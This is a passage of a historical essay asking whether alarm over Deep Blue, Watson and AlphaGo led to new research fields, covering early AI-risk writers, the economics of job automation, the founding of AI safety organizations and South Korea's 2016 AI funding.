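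The company went further and denied that Deep Blue was AI at all. Korf (1997), in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*, reported that IBM had included this question in the FAQ on its website and answered "no". IBM seemed to mean that the machine didn't imitate human thought. Korf, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, replied that AI had never been limited to imitating people. Deep Blue looked ahead on the assumption that both sides would choose their best moves, skipped lines that couldn't affect the decision, and used rules of thumb to score the positions it reached. AI researchers had developed that combination in the 1950s, largely for games such as chess.

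Korf suspected that IBM avoided the AI label because the field had a bad name. Researchers had been promising a world-champion chess program within ten years almost continuously since about 1960, and many computer scientists thought the field lacked rigor. Successful specialties such as computer vision and speech understanding had set up their own conferences, and people in them often no longer called themselves AI researchers. Korf wanted the field to reclaim chess and turn a victory over the world champion into a "public relations bonanza".

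He presented this argument at a workshop that the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held on the match. AAAI's *Deep Blue Versus Kasparov* (1997) lists thirteen papers, on subjects including the anatomy of chess programs, better games for contests between minds and machines, and what it means to attribute intelligence to a computer. None of the titles mentions danger or control. The nearest is "What's Wrong With Hal?", which refers to the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Titles are only a rough guide to what people said there, but they suggest that the researchers mainly wanted to know what the match meant for AI as a science.

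Kasparov asked for a ten-game rematch. IBM declined and retired Deep Blue, which never competed again, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. Kasparov recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that IBM shut down the project once it had the publicity it wanted, and that other chess computing projects around the world lost their sponsors too. Kasparov was not a neutral witness, and computer chess did survive, since he played another program, Deep Junior, in 2003. Still, a sponsor that pays for a machine to beat the world champion has little reason to keep paying after the machine wins.

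The engineers' knowledge went into chess and computer design. The wiki's bibliography up to 2002 includes articles on Deep Blue's chips, the discovery of chess knowledge and tuning how positions were scored, along with a memoir by Feng-hsiung Hsu, who led the chip design. A list compiled by chess programmers would leave out work on other subjects, so it can't show that nobody wrote about AI risk.

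### Did the match cause anything that came later?

Some people did write about the dangers of very capable machines between 1997 and 2002. If the Deep Blue match had prompted them, they would probably have mentioned it when explaining why they were worried.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote his first paper on the subject within months of the match. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, used "superintelligence" for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He called it a contentious question whether programmers could arrange such a machine's motivations so that it would never harm people, which is close to the central problem of AI safety. But he never mentioned Deep Blue. His forecast started from an estimate of how much computation the brain does:

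10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses each × 100 signals a second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations a second

That was an upper limit, and the roboticist Hans Moravec gave a lower estimate of 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹², so speed had to double about six times to reach the lower figure. At twelve to eighteen months per doubling, that would take six to nine years. Bostrom, whose argument did not depend on Kasparov's loss, gave a range of 2004 to 2008.

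Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, did use the match to check his estimate of the computing power needed to do the brain's work. A computer could do the retina's work at about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so its work should take about 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue's special chips were equivalent to 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, in which case the close match supported the estimate.

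That support is very weak, because Moravec had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. The same reasoning would put the brain at 9 million MIPS if Kasparov could apply a third of his brainpower to chess, and at 900 million if he could apply only a three-hundredth. Without the chess example, Moravec would still have had his retina calculation and his forecast that cheap computers would match the brain in the 2020s. The economist Robin Hanson questioned the paper, and he and Moravec debated whether progress depended on the computers typical researchers had or on the biggest ones available (Hanson and Moravec 1998).

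The most famous warning of the period came from Bill Joy, cofounder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. His essay in *Wired*, *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), traces his unease to a conversation in the autumn of 1998 in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that people would become robots or merge with them. Joy had thought of sentient robots as science fiction and was surprised to hear someone he respected call them a near-term possibility. In the summer of 1999, a physicist told him that molecular electronics had become practical. Until then, Joy had expected computer speeds to stop doubling around 2010. He now thought that machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000 might exist by 2030.

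Joy worried mainly about self-replication. A bomb explodes once, but a robot, an engineered germ or a microscopic machine might make copies of itself, and small groups might be able to build one without rare materials or large facilities. He rejected defensive shields as too slow to develop and about as dangerous as the things they were meant to stop. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment", he wrote, by which he meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research that leads to them.

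Joy never mentioned chess or Deep Blue. His one indirect connection to the match is that he quoted a book that troubled him, Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998), which repeats the comparison between Deep Blue and Kasparov's brain. But the passage he quoted is about superior robots driving humans out of existence through economic competition. Kurzweil, molecular electronics and a passage by the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski, are all much more likely to have influenced him.

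The essay got plenty of attention. Markoff (2000) reported on it in the *New York Times* and quoted Nathan Myhrvold of Microsoft, who said people had always made apocalyptic predictions about technology because change frightened them. MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) asked whether computer scientists should stop research that might lead to machines surpassing humanity, and answered "Absolutely not." In April 2000 Joy, Kurzweil and Moravec took part in a symposium at Stanford on "spiritual robots". The organizers' announcement began with the recent books by Kurzweil and Moravec. In *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned mainly with nanotechnology, called the symposium the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years.

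One reply to Joy cited Deep Blue as a reason for calm. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, Brown and Duguid (2000) called worries about robots premature. They wrote that despite successes like the chess machine, which they called "Big Blue", computer science was about as far as ever from building something with the common sense and social skills of a five-year-old. They also argued that governments, courts and protesters shape a technology as it develops, as they had with nuclear power, and that Joy had left them out.

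### What was missing in 1997

By May 2002, five years after the match, no known research post, grant or regular meeting on the dangers of AI could be traced to it. The Singularity Institute worked on those dangers, but its founding in 2000, after the match, doesn't show that the match led to it. A small grant or a student's change of career could have gone unnoticed, but a research field could hardly have, so the alarm counts as faded under the definitions used here.

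The alarm most clearly lacked respected AI researchers who wanted to take it up, the kind of high-status dissenters whom Frickel and Gross consider important to a new movement. In 1997 researchers complained instead, as Korf expressed it, that AI got too little credit. The field also had little to gain from warning that its machines might become too powerful, because it had a reputation for broken promises and the warning would have sounded like another boast.

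There is good evidence that outsiders also had little to work on. Korf noted that the team had published relatively little about Deep Blue. IBM was reluctant to discuss the machine's "knowledge" skills in public, according to the introduction to articles by Seirawan, Simon and Munakata (1997). Kasparov couldn't get a full set of printouts, and then IBM retired the machine. Even with full access, a researcher would have found a program that pursued the goal its designers had given it, in a game where the worst outcome was losing.

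The evidence about organizations is more mixed. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom wrote in 2000 that machine intelligence raised profound issues that philosophers "ought to start thinking about", which implies that few had started. But the Foresight Institute, founded in the late 1980s with the stated aim of helping society prepare for advanced technologies, had held its first conference on nanotechnology in 1989. A suitable organization may therefore have existed without anyone asking it to take on the problem.

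The role of money is even harder to judge. No donor appears in any of these accounts, but that doesn't mean every donor would have refused, and there was certainly money for chess computers. The 1997 alarm therefore doesn't show whether a rich enough donor could have created a field alone, as McCarthy and Zald's theory suggests.

Joy's essay is a slightly better test of what attention and status could do, because Joy had both. He proposed a system for verifying that people had given up the dangerous technologies, new protection for intellectual property, and a strong code of ethics for scientists and engineers. These proposals might have given lawyers and arms-control experts work. But he mainly asked computer scientists to stop some of their research, and he didn't offer them a technical problem to work on instead.

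## Where did the worry about Watson go?

Watson won its *Jeopardy!* match in February 2011 with $77,147, against $24,000 for Ken Jennings and $21,600 for Brad Rutter. *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011) reported that Jennings conceded by writing a line from *The Simpsons* on his screen: "I, for one, welcome our new computer overlords." Salon's *"Jeopardy" confirms our darkest technology fears* also opened with a joke about robots beating Jennings and then enslaving the human race. CIO's *IBM Watson makes it official* judged that Jennings was joking, "but not by much".

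Few people seem to have seriously feared a takeover, although a panel of AI researchers had discussed such fears at Asilomar two years earlier. David Ferrucci, who led Watson's development, told Markoff that people asked him whether Watson was HAL. He preferred to compare it to the computer on *Star Trek*, which answers questions and asks some of its own.

The serious worry was about office jobs. Jennings wrote in Slate that he and Rutter were the first "knowledge-industry workers" to lose their work to the new machines, and that they wouldn't be the last. He had expected Watson to rely on shallow tricks, but the way it worked through a clue sounded much like his own.

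Markoff expanded on this in a second article, excerpted in History of Information's *IBM's Watson Question Answering System Defeats Humans at Jeopardy!*. Economists had traditionally held that automation destroys jobs in the short run but growth creates more in the long run, as it did when people left farming. Markoff doubted that this would still hold once machines could handle human language. He thought virtually any job answering questions by telephone would soon be at risk, and pointed to how quickly ATMs had displaced bank tellers.

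After Deep Blue, many people had taken comfort from the thought that the machine could do only one thing. Martin Ford, a software entrepreneur, argued in *Will IBM's Watson put your job in jeopardy?* (2011) that a machine could take people's jobs without being generally intelligent, because nearly all jobs are specialized. He agreed that Watson was a specialized program and that human-like AI was decades away, if it was possible at all. He complained that few economists, if any, would admit that very high unemployment might become normal.

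An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2011) was calmer, and predicted that people would move to work that human brains do better. Its example was a clue that confused Watson: "Look in this direction and you'll see the wainscoting." People can work out that the answer is "down" because they have bodies.

### A book about unemployment

Two academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, soon came to agree in part with Ford. Their short e-book *Race Against the Machine* came out in October 2011, eight months after the match.

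In a summary of their book *Race Against The Machine*, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) began by asking why companies still weren't hiring in 2010, even though spending on equipment and software had returned to 95 percent of its peak. Unemployment in the United States had risen by more than 5.7 percentage points between May 2007 and October 2009, in the recession that followed the financial crisis. They argued that technology was advancing so fast that many workers' skills had lost their value. Other explanations were that the economy was growing too slowly or that innovation had slowed down.

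To explain why computers were now taking on more human work, Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's *Race Against the Machine* (2011) borrowed a story from Kurzweil about an emperor who agrees to pay one grain of rice for the first square of a chessboard and twice as many for each square after it. He can afford the roughly 4 billion grains he owes halfway across the board, but not the amounts that soon follow. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought computing was entering the second half of the board, and their early examples were Google's driverless car, machine translation and Watson. They were fairly optimistic about remedies, which included better education and companies that organize work so that people and machines do it together.

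Watson was one example among several, and probably not the one that changed Brynjolfsson and McAfee's minds. *What Clever Robots Mean for Jobs* (Aeppel, 2015) reports that Brynjolfsson had long dismissed fears about automation. He began to doubt himself in 2010, some months before Watson's match, when Google announced that its driverless cars had covered more than 1,000 miles of American roads. The pair's next book, *The Second Machine Age* (Brynjolfsson and McAfee, 2014), did mention watching a computer beat Harvard and MIT students at *Jeopardy!*, along with riding in a driverless car and handling a 3D-printed metal bowl.

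Job figures prompted the alarm in the first book. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How the Digital Revolution is Affecting Employment* quotes a *New York Times* report that the pair had planned a book called *The Digital Frontier*, about a "cornucopia of innovation", but changed course because employment had not recovered over the previous two years. MIT Technology Review's *How Technology Is Destroying Jobs* (2013) also reports that they first set out to explain the benefits of the new technologies.

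Their main evidence also predated Watson. Brynjolfsson liked to show a chart in which American productivity and employment rose together for decades after World War II, until 2000, when productivity kept rising and employment didn't. Watson, which appeared in 2011, couldn't have caused a gap that opened in 2000, and several labor economists doubted that computers in general had caused it. Richard Freeman of Harvard told MIT Technology Review that nobody really knew the cause. David Autor of MIT saw little evidence that it had to do with computers. Global trade and two financial crises were plausible alternative explanations.

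Watson became a convenient symbol of automation. The Economist's *Robocolleague* (2013) opened with the quiz match and reported that many people saw Watson as part of a trend toward replacing workers. But it also cited a 2009 book in which Ford had already made a bleaker case. High unemployment gave economists a strong reason to study automation even without Watson's win, so the match probably made the question more popular but didn't prompt them to ask it.

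### Where the 47 percent came from

The most famous number in the debate came from *The Future of Employment*, an Oxford paper by Frey and Osborne (2013), which estimated that 47 percent of American employment, or about 65 million jobs, was at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne cited weak labor markets and *Race Against the Machine* as background, and pointed to Watson's work at a cancer hospital as a sign that computers were already taking on diagnosis. Bostrom and several of his colleagues gave them suggestions, so people who worried about superintelligence had some contact with this research, but the paper was only about jobs.

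Frey and Osborne began with O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes what each occupation involves. They matched it to employment figures for 702 occupations. With a group of machine learning researchers, they then hand-labeled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. An occupation got a 1 if computers could do every task in it, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

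Next they picked nine O\*NET scores for things that machines did badly in 2013. Three concerned physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped spaces), two concerned creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concerned social skill (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). A statistical model called a Gaussian process classifier learned from the 70 labels how these scores related to automation. Roughly speaking, it assumes that occupations with similar scores should have similar labels. It gives each occupation a number f, which it converts into a probability:

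P(automatable) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

If f is 0, the probability is 0.5, which is roughly what the model gives an occupation that resembles none of the 70. Frey and Osborne counted occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk, which meant f had to exceed about 0.85. Those occupations accounted for 47 percent of employment in 2010, with another 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk. Most jobs in transportation, office support and production were at high risk, while most in management, education and healthcare were at low risk.

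To check the model, they trained it on half of the labeled occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. This shows that they labeled jobs consistently, but nobody could yet know whether the labels were right. If everyone in the room was too optimistic about driverless trucks, the model would have repeated that error for similar jobs among the other 632.

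Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually disappear. That number also depends on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, which they left out. They gave the timescale as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". In the *Wall Street Journal*, Aeppel dropped these qualifications and turned the estimate into a forecast that machines would do nearly half of current jobs within two decades.

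### What other economists made of it

Frey and Osborne reached their 47 percent figure by treating everyone in an occupation alike. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different things, and that even high-risk occupations often include many tasks that are hard to automate. Suppose the model rates bookkeepers as high risk, but 80 out of 100 bookkeepers spend much of the week advising clients. Frey and Osborne's method would count all 100 as at risk, while a method based on each worker's tasks might count only 20.

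Using such a method, Arntz and colleagues found that an average of 9 percent of jobs were automatable across 21 mostly rich countries, ranging from 6 percent in Korea to 12 percent in Austria. Their figure for the United States was also 9 percent, so the gap between 47 and 9 percent comes from the method, not the choice of countries. The lower number isn't necessarily the better forecast, because it still depends on a judgment about what machines can do, which goes out of date as machines improve.

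The two groups did agree about who was most exposed. Frey and Osborne found that the risk fell as wages and education rose. The World Economic Forum's *A robot is coming for your job?* (2016), which summarizes the later study, reports that less educated workers faced more automation in every country.

Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, asked why two centuries of labor-saving machinery hadn't put most people out of work. President Johnson had set up a commission on much the same problem in 1964. Autor's main answer was that when machines take over some tasks, the remaining tasks usually become more valuable. He illustrated this with the O-ring model, in which one failed step ruins the whole product. The model is named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*.

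Suppose a product takes ten steps, and nine of them each succeed 90 percent of the time. All nine succeed with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39 percent. Replacing a worker who fails half the time at the tenth step with one who never fails therefore raises the overall success rate by 19 percentage points. If computers make the other nine steps 99 percent reliable, the same replacement raises it by 46 points, which makes the good worker more than twice as valuable as before.

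Autor used Markoff's example of bank tellers to support the opposite conclusion. The average branch had over a third fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988, but ATMs made branches cheaper to run. This, along with deregulation, helped increase the number of urban branches by over 40 percent. The number of tellers grew from about 500,000 in 1980 to 550,000 in 2010, but the labor force grew faster, so tellers became a smaller share of it. Aeppel, who used lower counts, reported that the number of tellers fell from 472,000 in 2007 to 361,000 by 2015.

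Autor thought workers had some reason to worry. Computers had taken over much clerical and factory work that paid middle-class wages, while jobs had multiplied at the top and bottom of the pay scale. But he thought journalists and even experts tended to overstate how far machines replace people.

### Why economics could take up the question

Economists could start work on the question at once because they already had most of what they needed. O\*NET described 903 occupations in detail, and government statistics gave employment and pay for most of them. In 2003, Autor and colleagues had modeled jobs as bundles of routine and non-routine tasks. The economist Alan Blinder had used O\*NET to estimate that 22 to 29 percent of American jobs could move abroad, and Frey and Osborne adapted this kind of study to automation. Autor, Freeman and Brynjolfsson already had university posts, and Autor's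 essay appeared in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, which he had edited until the year before.

Krauthammer's worry about Deep Blue had none of these advantages. Nobody could quantify how far machines like Deep Blue would escape human understanding, whereas economists could dispute the 47 percent estimate and had a rival one within three years.

Some economists resisted the worry, as Frickel and Gross would expect. Autor told Aeppel that when he was in graduate school, anyone who worried about technology was "viewed as a dummy". In a University of Chicago survey of top economists, 88 percent agreed that automation had not historically reduced American employment. Brynjolfsson and McAfee challenged this view from inside a leading university with productivity and employment figures, so their colleagues could hardly ignore them. Many took up the question but rejected the alarming answer.

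The book singled out another MIT economist, Frank Levy, for writing in 2004 that computers wouldn't be able to drive in traffic. Levy was unhappy about this, and the argument inspired him to bring economists and engineers together. By 2015 they were meeting about once a month.

By February 2016, five years after the match, the worry about Watson counted as absorbed. Economists were working on it under their usual job titles and publishing in their usual journals. The word "absorbed" may overstate the match's influence, since they would probably have done most of this work anyway.

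A more specialized economics of AI began later. In September 2017 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, held its first AI conference in Toronto and invited 30 leading economists to set a research agenda for the next twenty years. The Sloan Foundation, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, the University of Toronto's Creative Destruction Lab and an NBER program on digitization supported it. The three outside sponsors paid again the next year, according to NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. Sloan also supported a workshop for young scholars the day before the 2018 conference (NBER, 2018). By the third conference, the participants came from nine areas of economics, including labor, finance and health, according to one of the organizers on the blog Digitopoly (2019).

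This looks like a small field within economics, with repeated funding, training and a yearly meeting, but Watson is unlikely to have caused it. In their introduction to the papers from the first conference, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb attributed the excitement about AI to machine learning, whose uses had grown substantially since 2012. They also wrote that there was still little economics research on AI, and that most of it drew on older technologies such as factory robots.

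Researchers outside economics also took up the subject, often with other concerns. *The influence of technology on the future of work* (Subramony, Kepes and colleagues, 2023) analyzed peer-reviewed publications from seven areas, including psychology and engineering, and found four clusters totaling 533 papers. Only 121, or 23 percent, were about the effect of automation on employment. More than half (297) were about algorithmic management, in which software assigns and supervises work on online platforms. Another 68 covered the adoption of digital technology after disruptions, and 47 covered workers' experiences in the gig economy. These totals don't show how the number of papers changed after 2011, but the largest topic was one that commentators on Watson had hardly raised.

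Work on Frey and Osborne's question also continues. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents an index of how exposed each occupation is to AI and examines how the choice of measurement affects the result.

### Watson after the quiz

Right after the match, IBM planned to announce a Watson-based assistant for doctors, which Markoff reported might be available in as little as 18 months. But according to Lohr's *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (2021), the company had very little to sell. Ferrucci had warned his colleagues that Watson found word patterns for a trivia game and might well fail a second-grade reading test. Customers still clamored for their own Watson, and IBM's managers decided to start with cancer.

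Most of the cancer projects failed. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over four years on a system to recommend treatments, but Watson handled doctors' notes poorly and couldn't read the hospital's new electronic records. The hospital gave up in 2016. IBM also shelved Watson for Oncology, which it had developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering, the hospital Frey and Osborne had cited in 2013. IBM spent more than $4 billion on companies with medical data, and Lohr thought it would clearly never get much of that money back.

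Watson did better at more routine work. By 2021 it was a set of software tools for tasks such as accounting and customer service, and IBM reported 40,000 customers. Businesses used one of them, Watson Assistant, to automate customer inquiries, which is close to the telephone work that Markoff had expected machines to take over. Lohr doesn't say how many jobs, if any, this replaced.

Watson's failures in medicine probably did little to reduce the worry about jobs. MD Anderson ended its Watson project in 2016, the year articles about AI and work peaked in the newspapers that Cools and colleagues studied. The first NBER conference followed a year later. By then the worry was based on driverless cars, robots and machine learning in general, so it could survive Watson's troubles in hospitals. Coverage fell after 2016, and Lohr concluded in 2021 that AI would change the economy gradually, without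 a cataclysm. But Watson's troubles are only one of many possible reasons for the decline, and no known poll measured public opinion of Watson before and after it failed.

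## Did AlphaGo start AI safety research, or arrive after it had started?

By March 9, 2016, when AlphaGo played its first game against Lee Sedol, people who worried about AI had already held a conference, written a research agenda, given out grants and founded a laboratory. AlphaGo therefore can't have started AI safety research. It could still have sped up the field, and the evidence for or against that is what happened over the next year and the reasons people gave at the time.

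### Before the match

The public worry of these years did not start with a machine beating a champion. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, raised the subject at an AI conference in 2013. In April 2014 he and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark warned in an article that people might not be able to control AI in the long run. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published that summer, argued that a machine much smarter than people might pursue a badly chosen goal and be very hard to stop. In October the entrepreneur Elon Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon.

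Also in 2014, Tegmark and others founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) calls the conference a landmark. Belfield worked at a Cambridge center that studies such risks and is hardly a detached observer, but nobody disputes the dates. The conference led to a research agenda and an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed. The institute then ran a three-year grant program, funded mostly by Musk.

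Two more organizations took an interest before the end of 2015. In August, the charity evaluator GiveWell published a short overview, *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, as part of the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), which looked for causes that large donors should support. In December, Musk and others founded OpenAI, then a nonprofit, with $1 billion in commitments.

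| Date | Event | Under way before the match? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summer 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Yes |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference and open letter | Yes |
| December 2015 | OpenAI founded | Yes |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | – |
| May 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI risk a major priority | Partly: it had co-funded the 2015 grants and studied the subject for about a year |
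| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI opens at Berkeley under Russell | Partly: Russell's concern was at least three years old |
| October 2016 | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opens in Cambridge | Yes: the Leverhulme Trust had announced the money in December 2015 |
| January 2017 | Asilomar conference | Partly: the institute behind the Puerto Rico conference held it |

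The table does not change if the event's date is moved back to January 27, 2016, when DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion.

Opening dates can mislead about whether the match led to a centre's creation. The Leverhulme Centre had its funding three months before the match but opened seven months after it.

The Asilomar conference took place at the same California site as the smaller 2009 meeting of AI researchers. It produced a list of principles that several thousand researchers signed, and according to Belfield, other groups then produced over a dozen sets of their own. That may well be the biggest public success of the period after the match. But the organizers had used much the same method two years earlier, bringing leading researchers together and then publishing a statement for others to sign.

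### Publications had started to rise

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted publications from 1985 to 2019 and found that research activity had increased significantly since 2015. They searched three databases for terms such as "reward hacking", "value alignment" and "adversarial examples" (inputs designed to fool a model), and adjusted each search until about 90 percent of sampled results were relevant. These counts are consistent with the conference dates.

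They are much less useful for judging how fast research on loss of control was growing. Interpretability contributed more to the growth than any other topic, and the search for it matched nearly anything that contained "interpretable" and "artificial intelligence". The technical journal with the most articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Common keywords included decision trees and fuzzy systems, which are older techniques with little connection to superintelligence. Much of the rise probably came from engineers who wanted a medical or industrial system to explain its output.

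Topics closer to Bostrom's worry were still small at the end of the period. Juric and colleagues describe value alignment, the problem of giving a machine goals that match people's, as growing suddenly from relative obscurity. Reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, was only emerging. But their counts leave out work that appeared only on blogs and research that organizations decided not to publish.

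The counts also can't show whether AlphaGo made an existing rise steeper, because Juric and colleagues report the number of papers, not their share of all AI research. AI policy was the only topic that clearly took off after the match, and it had no significant amount of work until 2018. By then several governments had published AI plans, and AlphaGo had influenced some of those plans.

### What founders and funders said

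*AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016), published by the Future of Life Institute a week after the last game, included reactions from several researchers. It reported that a few months earlier, most AI researchers would have put a victory over the best human players about a decade away. Progress in Go programs had stalled for years. Experts thought a program would have to break the board into parts, as people do, and then recombine them to judge a move.

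DeepMind built AlphaGo, which won, by combining existing techniques and using more computing power. Russell told Conn that, seen from a distance, "there isn't anything really radically new" in its design. The idea of searching through possible moves dates from 1913, neural networks from the 1940s, and reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through rewards, from the 1950s. Even the newest technique, playing out many possible continuations of a game to see who wins, was at least a decade old.

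AlphaGo had beaten Lee with old ideas, which was more disturbing to someone already worried about AI than a new invention would have been. The next advance might not have to wait for a new idea, and nobody could be sure how much further the old ones would go. Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher who had co-founded the institute, called the match "another indication that AI is progressing faster than even many experts anticipated". She thought fewer breakthroughs might remain before general AI than people had believed. Russell said the techniques might be more powerful than researchers had thought, and that he was glad the score wasn't 5–0.

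Both were committed to the subject before the match. By writing "another," Krakovna presented AlphaGo as further evidence for a view she already held. Conn also wrote that AI researchers weren't worried that AlphaGo would soon lead to humanity's destruction.

The most detailed statement by a funder came on May 6, seven weeks after the match. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, published two essays explaining why AI risk would be a major priority for the organization that year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10 percent or more. He meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

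Karnofsky said he had spent a fair amount of time on the question over the previous year. The survey he considered most useful implied a 10 percent chance of broadly human-level AI by 2024 (median answer) or 2034 (mean answer). He didn't trust it much, because he thought the experts had answered off the cuff. He relied more on long conversations with three friends who were junior researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about recent progress and remaining obstacles.

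In the companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky explains what had changed his mind. He had long considered the problem important and neglected, but doubted that anyone could do useful work on it so early. He dropped that doubt because he now thought transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, in which case present-day research could still be relevant, and because his conversations had persuaded him that there were technical problems worth working on immediately. When "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a list of such problems, appeared that June, he added a link to it. He used DeepMind's Atari-playing program to show non-technical readers how a learning system might go wrong.

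AlphaGo could have influenced the first of these reasons. Karnofsky based his forecast partly on recent progress in AI, and AlphaGo won a decade earlier than experts had expected. He also wrote that without his 20-year estimate, AI would probably still have been a focus area, though with lower priority. The match might therefore have moved AI up his list of priorities, but it is unlikely to have put AI there, because Open Philanthropy had published its overview seven months before the match and had helped pay for the 2015 grants.

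Public alarm seems to have influenced Karnofsky even less. He thought that far too little research was under way "despite recent media attention". He also believed efforts to publicize the risks had already contributed to inaccurate coverage, which might lead to premature regulation.

*More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist's account from that September, also credits people who were active earlier. It reported that the Future of Life Institute had helped persuade Karnofsky, and that this had led to the grant for Russell's new center. Karnofsky's own essays give more weight to his talks with researchers, but the accounts are compatible because both describe people persuading him over many months.

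### South Korea tries to catch up

AlphaGo caused much stronger alarm in South Korea, where Go is a source of national pride and Lee was a celebrity. Gizmodo reported that after the first game, the lead Go reporter at the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo told New Scientist that the night had been gloomy and that "many people drank alcohol". South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* quotes a headline about the "horrifying evolution" of AI. The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol evolves via AI* described despondency and fear among ordinary Koreans as well as Go players. It told them not to be so frustrated, since a robot goalkeeper had also stopped two of three penalties by Lionel Messi.

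*Us vs. Them* (2017), a study presented at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, examined this fear by interviewing 22 people about how they saw AI and how their views changed as they followed the match. Participants tended to talk about AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a person, and feared that it might one day threaten their existence. The interviews can show what the fear was like, but 22 people are too few to show how common it was. The researchers took the fear as a reason for more work in their own field, which they wanted to study how people deal with algorithms as well as with screens and buttons. A South Korean government technology agency funded the study.

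The press quickly turned to the economy. The day after the last game, *The AlphaGo shock*, a JoongAng Ilbo editorial in the Korea JoongAng Daily, argued that South Korea had relied too heavily on hardware such as memory chips and should use the shock to catch up in software. The Korea Herald's *Reality check* called the fears about jobs and human survival overblown. It expressed more concern about an official 2015 report that had scored the country's AI technology at 75, against 100 for the United States and about 89 for Japan.

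On March 17, two days after the last game, the government promised to spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on AI over five years. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reports that the government would support a research institute that companies including Samsung, LG and Hyundai were setting up near Seoul. President Park Geun-hye said the country was "ironically lucky" because it had learned the importance of AI from the AlphaGo shock before it was too late. Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, which quotes her, adds that the institute was reportedly already planned and that the match sped it up.

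Much of the money wasn't new either. Later in 2016 a researcher at a government science-planning institute, Lee Dong-wook (이동욱), in *지능정보 분야 투자우선순위 설정에 관한 연구*, a paper on priorities for AI investment, worked out what the government would have spent anyway. Its 2016 budget already contained 135.2 billion won for AI research. If spending followed its existing trend until 2020, the five years would come to:

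135.2 + 142.0 + 145.4 + 155.1 + 166.4 = 744.1 billion won

That left roughly 260 billion won in additional money, about a quarter of the promised trillion. The estimate depends on the trend, since only the first figure was an actual budget. In August the government also announced a 768-billion-won AI project, and it isn't clear how much of that overlapped with the March promise.

Lee Dong-wook divided the 2016 budget into thirteen technical categories, and none of them was for safety. Brain science received 47.6 billion won, while machine learning, which AlphaGo used to beat Lee Sedol, received 2.9 billion. After the announcement, ministries and companies competed fiercely for the new funds, and some relabeled existing projects as AI. However, the experts he consulted asked for a body to deal with issues such as regulation, ethics and responsibility.

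The Korean government also promised a second strategy, on AI's effects on society, according to the World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* A general plan for an "intelligent information society" followed in December 2016. Sung and Hwang (2017), in *A Review of Intelligent Society Studies*, describe that plan as a response to the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a phrase for a new era of smart machines that the World Economic Forum had popularized just before the match.

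Maeng (2018), in *“Alphago Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society*, argues that the terms "AlphaGo shock" and "Fourth Industrial Revolution" were useful because they were vague. People who meant different things by them could support the same investments. This resembles Frickel and Gross's point about framing, since officials knew very well how to respond to a foreign competitor but had little idea how to respond to a frightening machine.

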